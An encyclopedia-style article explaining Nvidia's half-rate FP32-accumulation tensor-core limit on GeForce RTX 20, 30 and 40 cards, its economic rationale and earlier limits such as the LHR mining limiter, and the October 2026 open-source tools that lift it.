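# The October 2026 unlock of Nvidia's half-speed AI limit on RTX 20, 30 and 40 graphics cards

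## Tensor cores and the half-speed limit

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, also sells consumer graphics cards under the name GeForce, mainly for games, though many people run AI models on them at home. Across the GeForce RTX line, which began with the RTX 20 series in 2018, one common kind of AI arithmetic runs at half the speed that the same chips reach in Nvidia's more expensive workstation cards. In October 2026, independent developers published open-source tools that lift this limit on the RTX 20, 30 and 40 series, whose chip designs Nvidia calls Turing, Ampere and Ada. Nvidia had never hidden the limit, which anyone could find in its specifications, as Shane Downing pointed out in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked*.

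### What a tensor core computes

A graphics card has its own memory and a processor that applies one operation to thousands of numbers at the same time. This suits neural networks as well as it suits drawing, where every pixel needs similar treatment. A neural network consists largely of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and arranged in grids called matrices. To run the network, the computer repeatedly multiplies these grids by grids of input data. In an introduction for developers, Nvidia describes nearly all the computation in a neural network as multiplication and addition over large grids.

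A tensor core is a circuit that takes three small blocks of numbers, A, B and C, and computes A × B + C in one instruction. For each entry of the answer, it multiplies the numbers in a row of A by those in a column of B in pairs, adds up the products and then adds the matching entry of C. With 4-by-4 blocks, each of the 16 entries takes four multiplications and four additions, which makes 64 "multiply-adds" in total. According to a table in Nvidia's paper on the Ampere design, a Turing tensor core does 64 FP16 multiply-adds per clock cycle. A tensor core in an Ampere GeForce card does 128, but each section of the chip has half as many tensor cores, so each section's total is the same.

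Real matrices can have thousands of rows and columns, so software cuts them into blocks and passes the blocks through the tensor cores. The C input carries the running total from one step to the next, and adding to this total is called accumulation. The half-speed limit depends on the number format the chip uses for the total.

### Number formats and accumulation

Computers store numbers with a fractional part in a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, a few bits (the exponent) give the size, and the rest (the mantissa) give the digits. Adding exponent bits widens the range of values a format can hold, while adding mantissa bits reduces the gaps between them.

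| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Total bits | Every whole number is exact up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 32 | 16,777,216 |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 19 | 2,048 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 16 | 2,048 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 16 | 256 |

FP16 and BF16 take half the memory of FP32. BF16 keeps FP32's range by storing fewer digits. Programs never store numbers in TF32. In TF32 mode, the tensor core reads ordinary FP32 numbers, ignores their finer digits when multiplying, and returns an FP32 result. INT8 and INT4 hold whole numbers in 8 and 4 bits, and FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format. People use all three to fit trained models into less memory.

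The last column of the table shows why accumulation needs care. Suppose a running total in FP16 has reached 2048. Between 2048 and 4096, FP16 can represent only every second whole number. The sum 2048 + 1 falls midway between 2048 and 2050, and the standard rounding rule gives 2048, the neighbour whose last binary digit is zero. The added 1 is lost, and so is every 1 added after it. A chip that added ten thousand ones this way would finish at 2048, whereas in FP32 it would reach 10,000.

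Actual tensor cores are less crude than this because they add several products at once. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) found in tests that Ada chips add FP16 products eight at a time. A total of ones added in batches of eight would stop growing at 16,384 instead of 2048. An entry in a large language model's matrix product is typically a sum of several thousand terms, most of them small and some of them negative, so the usual damage is a gradual loss of small terms, and the total seldom stops changing completely. FP16 also can't represent finite numbers above 65,504, so a total that goes past that becomes "infinity".

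FP32 accumulation avoids both problems and uses little extra memory because the inputs stay in 16 bits. According to an Nvidia programming guide, the tensor core multiplies the inputs, keeps each product in full precision and adds it to a total in FP32. The product of two FP16 numbers needs at most 22 binary digits and FP32 can hold 24, so the multiplication is exact. The addition is slightly less precise than standard FP32. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* found that Ada chips keep 24 binary places when adding FP16 or BF16 products and cut off the rest without rounding, and that they keep only 13 places for FP8.

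Of all AI work, training depends most on FP32 accumulation, because it changes the weights by tiny amounts over many steps and a less precise total loses those changes. When tensor cores were new, workshop slides from the Oak Ridge supercomputing centre, OLCF (2018), described FP16 accumulation as a mode for inference (running a finished model). Inference has since moved towards FP32 as well. Zo Ahmed, in TechSpot's *Modders unlock hidden AI power on Nvidia RTX 20-, 30-, and 40-series* (2026), writes that most training and a good deal of inference use FP32 accumulation, and that image generation and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new examples) rely on it heavily.

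Often there is no alternative to FP32 accumulation. Nvidia's specification tables list BF16 only with FP32 accumulation, and *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores*, a peer-reviewed study, gives FP32 as the accumulation format for both BF16 and TF32 on the A100, Nvidia's Ampere data-centre chip. A GeForce owner with a BF16 model therefore cannot avoid the limit by switching to a faster mode unless they convert the model to another format.

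### The half-rate limit in numbers

Nvidia's half-rate limit makes GeForce tensor cores run FP32-accumulation work at half the rate of FP16-accumulation work. The affected cards include the RTX 4090, the top card of the RTX 40 series.

In its Ada architecture paper, Nvidia gives the RTX 4090 128 "streaming multiprocessors", the identical processor blocks that make up most of the chip, each with four tensor cores. The chip's official top clock speed is 2.52 GHz, or 2.52 billion cycles a second. The missing ingredient is the number of operations per cycle, which the Ada paper leaves out. Nvidia's Ampere paper supplies it for the generation before: 512 multiply-adds per processor block. The industry counts a multiply-add as two operations, which makes 1,024. Carrying that figure over to Ada gives:

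- FP16 accumulation: 128 blocks × 2.52 billion cycles × 1,024 operations = 330.3 TFLOPS
- FP32 accumulation: 128 blocks × 2.52 billion cycles × 512 operations = 165.2 TFLOPS

A TFLOPS is a trillion arithmetic operations per second. Both results match Nvidia's published figures to the last digit, so the assumption about Ada holds. Nvidia also publishes figures twice as high for matrices in which half the entries are zero in a fixed pattern. Most AI software does not use such matrices, so the ordinary figures are the ones to compare.

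Independent measurements agree with the specifications. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports timings of single tensor-core instructions on an RTX 4090 running at 2.71 GHz, somewhat above its official clock. With one instruction size, the card reached 355.3 TFLOPS with FP16 accumulation and 177.8 with FP32. Dividing by the 128 blocks and the clock speed gives 1,024 and 513 operations per block per cycle. *Dissecting Tensor Cores via Microbenchmarks* (2022) reports similar tests of an Ampere card, the RTX 3070 Ti, which managed about 508 and 253 multiply-adds per block per cycle, each counting as two operations.

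The limit halves a tensor core's rate from 128 multiply-adds per cycle to 64. One common instruction multiplies a 16-by-16 block by a 16-by-8 block, which takes 2,048 multiply-adds, so a tensor core can process one every 16 cycles at full speed and every 32 at half speed. In the 2025 tests, the RTX 4090 took 24.6 cycles from issuing the instruction to having the result with FP16 accumulation, and 33.0 with FP32. On the A100, the same two instructions took 24.6 and 26.0 cycles, and their throughput differed by about 2%. FP32 accumulation is therefore not inherently slow, at least on a chip that has the circuits for it.

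The GeForce chips evidently have them too, because Nvidia sells the same chip designs in workstation cards that run at full rate. The table compares the RTX 4090 and two older GeForce cards with their workstation counterparts, using figures from the Ada paper and Nvidia's edition of it for professional cards.

| Card | Chip | Peak TFLOPS, FP16 accumulation | Peak TFLOPS, FP32 accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
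| GeForce RTX 2080 Ti | TU102 (Turing) | 113.8 | 56.9 |
| Workstation RTX 6000 | TU102 (Turing) | 130.5 | 130.5 |
| GeForce RTX 3090 Ti | GA102 (Ampere) | 160 | 80 |
| Workstation RTX A6000 | GA102 (Ampere) | 154.8 | 154.8 |
| GeForce RTX 4090 | AD102 (Ada) | 330.3 | 165.2 |
| Workstation RTX 6000 Ada | AD102 (Ada) | 364.2 | 364.2 |

The two Ampere cards show the limit most clearly. Both have 84 processor blocks, and the GeForce card is slightly faster with FP16 accumulation because it runs at a higher clock speed. With FP32 accumulation, the workstation card is almost twice as fast. Nvidia presumably limits the GeForce card to protect sales of the more expensive workstation card.

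The half-speed limit also seems to apply to at least one professional card, the L40, a data-centre model with the same AD102 chip. Nvidia's Ada paper lists it at 181 TFLOPS for FP16, twice its ordinary FP32 rate. The RTX 4090 has the same ratio, while the workstation RTX 6000 Ada reaches four times its FP32 rate. The newer RTX 50 cards also have the limit. Nvidia's 2025 paper on the Blackwell design lists the RTX 5090 at 419 TFLOPS with FP16 accumulation and 209.5 with FP32. The October tools do not cover that generation.

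### What the limit leaves alone

The RTX 4090 and the RTX 6000 Ada differ in clock speed and number of working blocks, so their headline figures are hard to compare directly. Dividing each figure by the card's clock speed and block count gives the number of operations per block per cycle, and any remaining difference between the cards is due to the limit.

| Kind of arithmetic | RTX 4090 | RTX 6000 Ada |
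|---|---|---|
| FP16 with FP16 accumulation | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| FP16 or BF16 with FP32 accumulation | 512 | 1,024 |
| TF32 | 256 | 512 |
| INT8 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| INT4 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Ordinary FP32, outside the tensor cores | 256 | 256 |

The limit halves tensor core speed for TF32, and for FP16 and BF16 with FP32 accumulation. It doesn't affect integer formats or ordinary FP32 arithmetic, which makes up most of the card's work in a game.

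It is less clear whether the limit covers FP8, because Nvidia's documents give conflicting figures. The Ada paper lists 660.6 TFLOPS for FP8 on the RTX 4090 with either kind of accumulation, which would mean no limit. The 2025 Blackwell paper repeats that figure for FP16 accumulation but lists 330.3 for FP32 accumulation. Evidence from users favours the Ada figures but isn't conclusive. A summary of one of the October tools on a forum for Korean users of the AI software PyTorch, *gpu-unlock* (2026), lists FP8 models among those that ran no faster after the unlock, along with INT8 and INT4 models and ordinary FP32 programs. If the limit did cover FP8, a tool that lifted it completely should have sped up the FP8 models. But the tool might have missed a separate FP8 restriction, or the models might have been limited by memory speed.

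### Memory bandwidth

A tensor core can multiply numbers only after they reach it. A model's weights sit in memory chips beside the processor, and memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can move between the two each second. Nvidia lists 1,008 gigabytes per second for the RTX 4090. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture* reports a measured bandwidth of about 930, or 92% of the theoretical figure.

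Dividing the peak tensor rate by the memory bandwidth gives the number of operations the tensor cores can do in the time the card takes to fetch one byte. For an RTX 4090, that is about 164 with the half-rate limit and about 328 without it. A job that needs fewer than 164 operations per byte gains nothing when the limit is removed, because memory bandwidth limits its speed in either case. A job that needs more than 328 could in principle run twice as fast, and a job between the two would see a smaller gain.

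Chatbots fall on both sides of this threshold, depending on what they are doing. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the card has to read all the model's weights again for each token. A model with 7 billion weights in a 16-bit format fills 14 gigabytes, which take about 14 milliseconds to read. The arithmetic is one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 14 billion operations, which take less than a tenth of a millisecond even at half rate. Doubling the tensor rate would save about 0.04 milliseconds out of 14. This is why Tom's Hardware and TechSpot both reported that the unlock barely changes how fast a chatbot writes.

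When the model reads the user's prompt, it can process all the tokens together, so it uses each weight it fetches from memory for all of them. For a 1,000-token prompt, the same model needs about 85 milliseconds of arithmetic at half rate and 42 at full rate, while fetching the weights still takes 14 milliseconds. Training and image generation also do a lot of arithmetic on each weight they fetch.

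All of these figures assume that the tensor cores never pause, which is what "peak tensor rate" means. A matrix-multiply test gives lower numbers because memory, power limits and imperfect software slow the calculation. A complete AI program also spends time on steps that don't use the tensor cores.

### Registers, firmware and drivers

A manufacturer can limit a chip's speed permanently in the hardware or with a setting that leaves the circuits intact. The specification tables don't show which method Nvidia used. The October tools could work because the limit on these three generations is a setting that software can change.

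Such settings are stored in registers, which are small storage locations inside a chip. Many registers hold numbers in the middle of a calculation, but some hold values that control how the chip behaves. These control registers lose their contents when the power goes off, so something has to set them again at every start.

On a graphics card, that job falls first to firmware, the low-level software that runs on the device itself. The card's startup firmware, called the VBIOS, is stored in a memory chip on the card, where it remains when the computer is off. When the user switches the computer on, the VBIOS gets the card's processor and memory running and puts a basic picture on the screen. The operating system, such as Windows or Linux, then starts and loads Nvidia's driver, the software that lets it use the card. The driver loads more firmware onto the card and takes over managing it, including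 its clock speeds and power. AI programs can send work to the card only after these steps.

Users can therefore change a card's behavior at several points. Replacing the VBIOS makes the change survive a restart, but a bad copy can leave the card unable to start. Modifying the driver is less risky for the card, but each new version from Nvidia undoes the change. According to TechSpot, the first of the October tools instead changes the relevant registers after the operating system begins to start but before Nvidia's driver loads, and the normal driver then takes over a card already running at full rate.

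## 2018 to 2025: Nvidia's limits and earlier attempts to lift them

GeForce cards have had the half-rate limit since they first got tensor cores, with Turing in September 2018. Nvidia included the lower rate in its first technical description of Turing, which it wrote for developers. The headline figure there for the GeForce RTX 2080 Ti is 113.8 "Tensor TFLOPS", which assumes FP16 accumulation, according to a footnote. A table further down lists the rate with FP32 accumulation, which is half as high. For the workstation card on the same chip, then called the Quadro RTX 6000, the two rates are equal.

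Nvidia's papers on Ampere, Ada and Blackwell have the same two rows. The table below uses them to show how much faster the workstation card is, in theory, than a top GeForce card with the same chip.

| Design | GeForce card | Workstation card | Workstation lead, FP16 accumulation | Workstation lead, FP32 accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing (2018) | RTX 2080 Ti | Quadro RTX 6000 | 15% | 129% |
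| Ampere (2020) | RTX 3090 Ti | RTX A6000 | −3% | 94% |
| Ada (2022) | RTX 4090 | RTX 6000 Ada | 10% | 120% |
| Blackwell (2025) | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 | 20% | 140% |

With FP16 accumulation, the cards differ in speed only because of their clock speeds and block counts. All eight do 1,024 operations per block per cycle in that mode, while the GeForce cards do 512 with FP32 accumulation. Nvidia has redesigned the tensor core three times since Turing and kept FP32 accumulation on GeForce cards at exactly half the FP16 rate.

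On Blackwell cards the limit clearly covers FP8, as Nvidia's newer figures suggest it already did on Ada. Nvidia lists the RTX 5090 at 838 TFLOPS for FP8 with FP16 accumulation and 419 with FP32, and the RTX PRO 6000 at 1,007.6 in both modes. The limit doesn't apply to FP4, a 4-bit format new to Blackwell, even though FP4 accumulates in FP32. Both cards do 4,096 FP4 operations per block per cycle. The only tensor-core figure on Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page is 3,352 "AI TOPS", the FP4 rate for matrices with half their entries zero. This is 16 times the card's rate for FP16 with FP32 accumulation.

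### Was the limit hidden?

Press reports in October 2026 often suggested that developers had discovered a secret. TechSpot wrote of "hidden AI power", and Olšan's *Odemykání GPU je zpět*, on the Czech site Cnews, said the restriction was apparently not common knowledge. Harper's *Modders Unlock GeForce RTX 20, 30 And 40 GPUs* (2026) described a barrier between Nvidia's professional and gaming cards that someone had finally breached.

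By October 2026, hardware reviewers had known about the half-speed limit for almost eight years. In December 2018, Smith (2018) reported in AnandTech's *NVIDIA Unveils “Titan RTX” Video Card* that GeForce cards ran FP32 accumulation at half speed, and included a table of relative rates that listed GeForce at "0.5x". The University of Tübingen's *Rtx 2080 ti* page, a specification sheet from its machine-learning computing service, also lists both rates.

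A buyer who did not read architecture papers could still easily miss the limit. In *RTX 3090 Peak Performance*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user asked how fast the card was with FP16 inputs and FP32 accumulation. The user had found 35.58 TFLOPS for both FP16 and FP32 in a popular graphics card database, but those are the rates for ordinary arithmetic outside the tensor cores. The reply pointed to Nvidia's Ampere paper, which gave the answer in a table.

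Calling the rate "hidden" is therefore wrong, though Nvidia did not advertise it. The word fits the mechanism better. In the text of the Ampere paper, Nvidia says only that throughput depends on the mode and the product, and refers readers to the tables, which list the half rate but not its cause.

### One chip at several prices

Sellers often want to charge different customers different prices for nearly the same thing. Economists call this price discrimination, and it relies on market segmentation, which means dividing customers into groups. Chip companies segment their customers by selling one design as several products with different features switched off.

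Slowing a product down can be profitable. Suppose 100 gamers would each pay up to $1,000 for a card and 10 companies would each pay up to $5,000. The seller would take in $110,000 by charging everyone $1,000, and only $50,000 by charging everyone $5,000. Charging gamers $1,000 and companies $5,000 would bring in $150,000, but the companies will buy the gaming card if it does everything they need.

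Now suppose the seller slows the gaming card at some work that companies care about and gamers don't, so that the card is worth only $2,000 to a company. A company that buys it for $1,000 still comes out $1,000 ahead. It will choose the full-speed card only if that leaves it at least as well off, so the seller can charge no more than $4,000. Total revenue is then $140,000. Making the gaming card less useful to companies lets the seller charge them more for the full-speed card.

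The practice is much older than AI chips. In 1990 IBM sold a cheaper laser printer, the LaserPrinter E, that printed five pages a minute instead of the standard model's ten. The two were almost identical inside, but IBM had added instructions that made the cheaper one wait.

Turing offers unusually clear evidence that the half-rate limit works this way. In December 2018 Nvidia released the Titan RTX, a $2,499 card with the same TU102 chip as the $1,199 GeForce RTX 2080 Ti. Smith reports that the Titan was about 15% faster at general graphics and computing work, had 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 11, and ran FP32 accumulation at full rate. For researchers who needed FP32 accumulation, the 2080 Ti cost about $21 per TFLOPS and the Titan $19. With FP16 accumulation, the 2080 Ti cost about $11 and the Titan still $19. The limit removed almost all of the price advantage that a GeForce card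 would otherwise have had for training. Smith wrote that Nvidia had market segmentation "down to a fine art" and called the removal of the limit a big part of the Titan's appeal to data scientists.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Titan RTX Review* also called the limit artificial and tested how much it mattered. When the reviewer trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, in mixed precision, the RTX 2080 Ti fell well behind the Titan, but by less than the specifications suggested. The review attributes this to FP32 accumulation being a small part of the training calculation. That can't be quite right, because the limit halves the rate of the whole multiply-and-add instruction, not just the addition. A more likely reason is that training also spends time on memory transfers and on steps outside the tensor cores. The Titan's larger memory also let it process more images at once, so the comparison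 doesn't isolate the limit's effect.

Workstation cards differ from GeForce cards in other ways, so the limit can't account for the whole difference in price. The RTX 4090 went on sale at $1,599 and the RTX 6000 Ada at about $6,800. The Nvidia paper on professional cards lists 48 gigabytes of memory for the RTX 6000 Ada, twice as much as the RTX 4090, and a power limit of 300 watts, compared with 450 for the RTX 4090. Buyers also pay for support and for drivers tested by makers of professional software. For someone whose model doesn't fit into 24 gigabytes, the extra memory may matter more than the tensor rate.

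Nvidia segments its professional range too. The L40 data-centre card also seems to run FP32 accumulation at half rate, although its Ampere predecessor, the A40, ran it at full rate. Nvidia's published figures imply that the L40 has half the RTX 6000 Ada's rate per block for INT8 and INT4 as well, a broader limit than GeForce cards have.

Nvidia does not seem to have given a reason for the half-rate limit in these years. Outsiders have offered an explanation, which the more careful of them present as an inference. Olšan writes that the limit is "probably" deliberate segmentation, meant to stop companies from buying gaming cards for work that Nvidia would prefer them to do on professional ones. He also observes that Nvidia apparently spared the operations that games use for DLSS, its AI method for sharpening and adding frames. The inference is strong because the same chips run at full speed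 in more expensive cards, and a manufacturing defect would not halve one kind of arithmetic on every card and leave the others untouched.

Scientific simulations often need FP64, or double precision, which uses 64 bits per number. Nvidia once limited FP64 artificially on consumer cards, but on Turing it is slow because of the hardware. According to bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres*, the artificial limit didn't affect games but massively slowed much general computing. In 2013, for example, the GeForce GTX 780 ran FP64 at 1/24 of its FP32 rate, while the first Titan, which had the same chip, ran it at a third. Each of Turing's processor blocks has 64 FP32 units and only two FP64 units, which Nvidia says are there so that FP64 programs run correctly. Turing workstation cards are just as slow at FP64, and software can't speed them up because the chips lack the necessary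 circuits.

### The data-centre clause

FP64 limits did little to protect Nvidia's professional sales once neural networks became popular, because neural networks don't need FP64. According to bit-tech, customers began to fill data centres with GeForce cards instead of the more expensive Tesla cards. Nvidia responded around the start of 2018 by adding a clause to its GeForce driver licence stating that the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing.

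The restriction applies to the driver, not the card. Owners may install a GeForce card anywhere, but it is of little use for AI without Nvidia's driver. The same licence forbids customers from using the software to provide commercial hosting services. A customer who breaks its terms automatically loses the licence and, according to Nvidia, must destroy every copy of the software.

Sources disagree about when the change took effect. *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on a forum run by the AI computer seller Lambda, gives 30 November 2017, citing the Japanese hosting company Sakura Internet. The Register (2018) found a cached copy of the licence from 31 December without the change. Perhaps Nvidia told some customers before it changed the public text. Either way, enforcement began quickly. TechPowerUp reported that Sakura suspended its GPU server offer after hearing from Nvidia.

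DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use* reports that Nvidia justified the ban by saying it had not built GeForce and Titan cards for data centres. It adds that many people saw the ban as a way to make customers buy the similar but more expensive Tesla cards. Nvidia's reason is partly plausible, since servers pack cards tightly and run them day and night, while gaming cards often blow hot air into the case. But mining farms use cards the same way, and the clause allows mining. That exception would make little sense if heat and wear were the main worry. It makes more sense if Nvidia wanted to protect Tesla sales, because miners were never going to buy Tesla cards.

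The clause also has a large gap because the licence does not define "datacenter". The post on Lambda's forum argues that the term could not reasonably cover a small rack in an office that staff use as remote workstations. Individuals and university groups with a few machines could keep training models on GeForce cards. The half-rate limit, which arrived with Turing less than a year later, slowed those users too, without requiring a definition or enforcement. Nothing public shows that Nvidia planned the two measures together.

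### The Lite Hash Rate limiter

The closest precedent for the October 2026 unlock involves a limit on mining cryptocurrency. Until 2022, people could mine Ethereum's currency by having computers make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle. The number of guesses per second is called the hash rate. Graphics cards were good at mining, and when Ethereum's price rose in the winter of 2020–21, miners bought so many that gamers struggled to find any.

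On 18 February 2021, a week before the GeForce RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia announced that the card's driver would recognise Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about 50%. The company said it wanted GeForce cards to go to gamers. It also said that the driver, chip and firmware verified one another, so that nobody could remove the limiter by changing the driver alone.

Within a month, in mid-March, Nvidia itself released a test driver, version 470.05, that let some RTX 3060 cards mine at full speed. Nvidia confirmed that the driver contained internal development code that removed the limiter in some configurations. It took the driver down, but people had already copied it. Cards shipped from mid-May required a newer driver, so the leaked one didn't work with them. Owners of earlier cards could keep using the leaked driver as long as they went without updates.

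On 18 May Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Nvidia said that by August more than 80% of the Ampere GeForce cards it was shipping had the limiter. But prices stayed far above Nvidia's list prices for the rest of the year. The cards were fast enough to be worth mining with even at half their hash rate, and the limiter did not recognise some other cryptocurrencies.

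Mining programs then bypassed the limit in two stages. A version of NBMiner released in August 2021 reached about 70% of the unrestricted rate on LHR cards. On 7 May 2022 NiceHash, which runs a mining marketplace, announced that its software could reach 100% on most of them, and NBMiner followed within days. This was just over 14 months after the launch of the RTX 3060. At first the full bypass did not cover two newer models, the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080.

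Between those two releases, in late February 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's systems and claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data. It threatened to publish files about Nvidia's hardware unless the company removed the limiter from the firmware of every RTX 30 card. A few days later it also demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source. Nvidia confirmed that the intruders had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information. It did not remove the limiter, and the group published part of what it had stolen, including source code for DLSS. Other criminals used leaked Nvidia certificates to make malware look like legitimate Nvidia software. In the same weeks someone offered a fake LHR unlocker that installed malware, and fake unlockers appeared again after the 2026 release.

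The limiter lost its purpose on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't need mining. About a month later, users found that Nvidia's new 522.25 driver no longer slowed mining on their cards. Nvidia did not publicize the change.

The 2026 unlock only loosely resembles the mining unlocks, though Olšan suggests that it works in much the same way. The LHR limiter had to detect a particular kind of program, so miners could get round it with programs that it failed to detect. The half-rate limit applies to every instruction of a certain type, whatever program issues it, so lifting it requires changing the state of the card. Olšan also draws a more useful comparison with the way Nvidia used driver updates to block mining unlocks, while an old driver without the restriction still worked for anyone who kept it.

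### Cards made only for mining

On the day it announced the limiter, Nvidia also announced a separate line of cards for miners, called Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMP). They had no display outputs, which made them useless for ordinary gaming. Nvidia argued that the line let it use chips that did not meet the requirements for GeForce cards, so mining would take fewer cards away from gamers. It also had a commercial benefit. After an earlier mining boom ended in 2018, used gaming cards had flooded the market and hurt sales of new ones, whereas used CMP cards would not compete with new GeForce cards because they could not drive a monitor.

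Miners were not very interested in the CMP cards. Nvidia's revenue from them was $550 million in the financial year that ended in January 2022, but quarterly revenue fell from a high of $266 million to $24 million. A GeForce card with a partly bypassed limiter mined nearly as well and kept its resale value.

The fastest model, the CMP 170HX, had the same GA100 chip as the A100, Nvidia's best data-centre card of the time. Nvidia restricted it so it would be of little use for anything but mining. Independent testers measured about 0.4 TFLOPS in ordinary FP32 multiply-adds, whereas the A100 reaches 19.5. The CMP card has 70 working processor blocks to the A100's 108, which explains only a small part of the gap. The restriction did not slow Ethereum mining, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth and integer operations.

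These cards became cheap when Ethereum mining ended, which attracted people interested in what restricted chips can do. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reported a software modification that made 64 gigabytes of memory usable on a CMP 170HX, a card that cost about $250 and that Nvidia had sold with 8 gigabytes. The developers behind the October unlock of GeForce cards reportedly built on work with CMP cards.

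### The 2023 tools for replacing the VBIOS

Owners have also tried to change what a card can do by modifying its startup firmware, the VBIOS. Olšan recalls that buyers could once switch on disabled parts of a gaming chip, which worked for a while on some cards from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor. The Radeon RX 460, for instance, gained extra processing units after a change to its VBIOS. Nvidia had largely blocked such changes in 2014 with its GeForce 900 series, which included a security processor inside the chip. This processor checks the VBIOS for a digital signature, a code that only Nvidia can produce, and the card won't start if the signature is missing or invalid.

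In August 2023, two developers known as Veii and Kefinator independently released tools that bypassed some of these checks. According to btarunr's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken*, the tools bypassed the signature check itself on models up to the RTX 20 series, so owners could edit the VBIOS and change clock speeds, voltages, power limits and fan behaviour. On the RTX 30 and 40 series, the signature check still worked, and the tools bypassed only a second check that ties a VBIOS to a particular manufacturer's model. Owners of those cards could install a VBIOS from a different card, but only an unmodified one.

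Swapping in another card's VBIOS could still be worthwhile. Some newer RTX 4090 cards were limited to 1.07 volts, and a swap could restore the 1.1 volts of earlier ones. Other cards could take a VBIOS with a higher power limit, which lets a card hold its top clock speed for longer under heavy load. But btarunr warns that tampering with the VBIOS voids the warranty, and one forum user who replied had lost two cards soon after installing a VBIOS meant for another model.

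None of the changes btarunr describes affects the half-rate limit. Giving a card more power makes FP16 and FP32 accumulation a little faster, but FP16 accumulation is still twice as fast. On the RTX 30 and 40 series, the intact signature check also prevented people from removing the limit by editing the VBIOS, and the first of the October 2026 tools does not modify the VBIOS.

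## October 2026: the limit is lifted on three generations

The first public tool to lift the half-rate limit was gpu-unlock, written by a developer known as Zagitta on the code-sharing site GitHub. At first the tool worked only on RTX 30 cards, but by 25 October 2026 the press was also reporting unlocks for the RTX 40 and RTX 20 series.

The RTX 30 series was a natural place to start. TechSpot describes a used RTX 3090 as the usual choice for running AI models at home, because 24 gigabytes of memory cost far less on a gaming card than on a workstation card. Zagitta's early GitHub description of *gpu-unlock* named only RTX 30 cards, and the stated aim was to match the instruction rate of their professional equivalents. In late October the tool supported four Ampere chips, according to *RTX 30シリーズのAI性能が最大2倍に*, an article on the Japanese software site ソフトアンテナ. Nvidia used those chips in the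 RTX 3060 and every faster RTX 30 card.

According to ソフトアンテナ, Zagitta's gpu-unlock repackages "CMP unlocker", a tool that lifts restrictions on Nvidia's mining cards, to run early in the computer's startup.

### Three projects and their dates

| Tool | GitHub account | Cards it was written for | Public by (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpu-unlock | Zagitta | RTX 30 series | 18 October |
| gpu-unlock-ada | JustAResearcher | RTX 40 series | 25 October |
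| turing-unlock | nlzy | RTX 2080 Ti | 27 October |

Each tool was available by the date given here and may have come out earlier. The 18 October date comes from the web address of a gpu-unlock test on ComfyUI Wiki, a site about the image-generation program ComfyUI. ソフトアンテナ links to that test. If the date is right, gpu-unlock had been public for about a week before most of the press noticed it.

The earliest dated news report here is *Felszabadították az Nvidia RTX 30-as kártyáit* (2026), published by the Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu on 24 October, and it covers only the RTX 30 series. Harper reported unlocks for all three generations a day later. The two newer tools did not necessarily come out overnight, because some outlets were behind, and ソフトアンテナ was still describing an RTX 30 tool on 26 October.

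Harper included a post on X, also dated 25 October, that listed test results for several cards. Its two figures for the RTX 4090 exactly match those TechSpot later attributed to gpu-unlock-ada, so JustAResearcher's tool was almost certainly public by then.

The origin of the RTX 20 result is less clear. The post listed a gain of about 85% for the RTX 2080 Ti, but TechSpot reported that nlzy measured gains of 36% to 64% with turing-unlock, depending on matrix size. The post's figure may come from a different test of the same tool, or someone may have published a second unlock for Turing. Some Turing unlock evidently existed by 25 October, but the earliest evidence of turing-unlock itself is TechSpot's link to it on 27 October.

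nlzy tested the tool on an RTX 2080 Ti with 22 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia sold the card with 11, but modified versions with twice as much are popular with people who build AI computers on a small budget. Turing tensor cores have no circuits for BF16 or TF32, so on these cards the unlock speeds up only FP16 work with FP32 accumulation.

Olšan gives the order of release as RTX 30, RTX 40 and then RTX 20, and implies that a single project grew to cover them all. Tom's Hardware reports three separate projects, and TechSpot links to each of them and says that other developers adapted Zagitta's module. TechSpot's version is more specific and probably right for October. Olšan's became a fair description by 1 December, when gpu-unlock itself covered all three series, according to the Korean forum summary *gpu-unlock*. Support for RTX 30 cards was stable by then, with more than 100 user reports,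 while support for the other two series was still experimental.

No version for the RTX 50 series appeared in October. Olšan found none when he wrote his article, and the *gpu-unlock* summary still listed those cards as unsupported in December. Nvidia's specifications show the same half rate for them, but neither source explains why they are unsupported. Nvidia may have protected the setting better on Blackwell, or the developers may not have tried.

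ソフトアンテナ reported on 26 October that gpu-unlock had passed 6,800 stars, the public bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like. By 1 December it had 21,653. The number of unlocked cards could be much lower than the star count, because many people who star a project never install it, or higher, if most users didn't star it.

Whether the developers used AI tools to write the software remains unknown. TechSpot's account of the three projects doesn't mention any.

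### How the unlock works

gpu-unlock is a kernel module for Linux. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and it controls the hardware and stops ordinary programs from reaching it directly. A module is extra code that runs inside the kernel and shares its access. Nvidia's own Linux driver also works through kernel modules, so gpu-unlock briefly gets much the same kind of access to the card that the driver gets a moment later.

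TechSpot reports that the module resets the card after changing the speed registers. ソフトアンテナ explains that when Nvidia's driver then loads, the card appears to the driver never to have had the limit. The module has to make the change before the driver loads because it can't change the speed once the driver has control.

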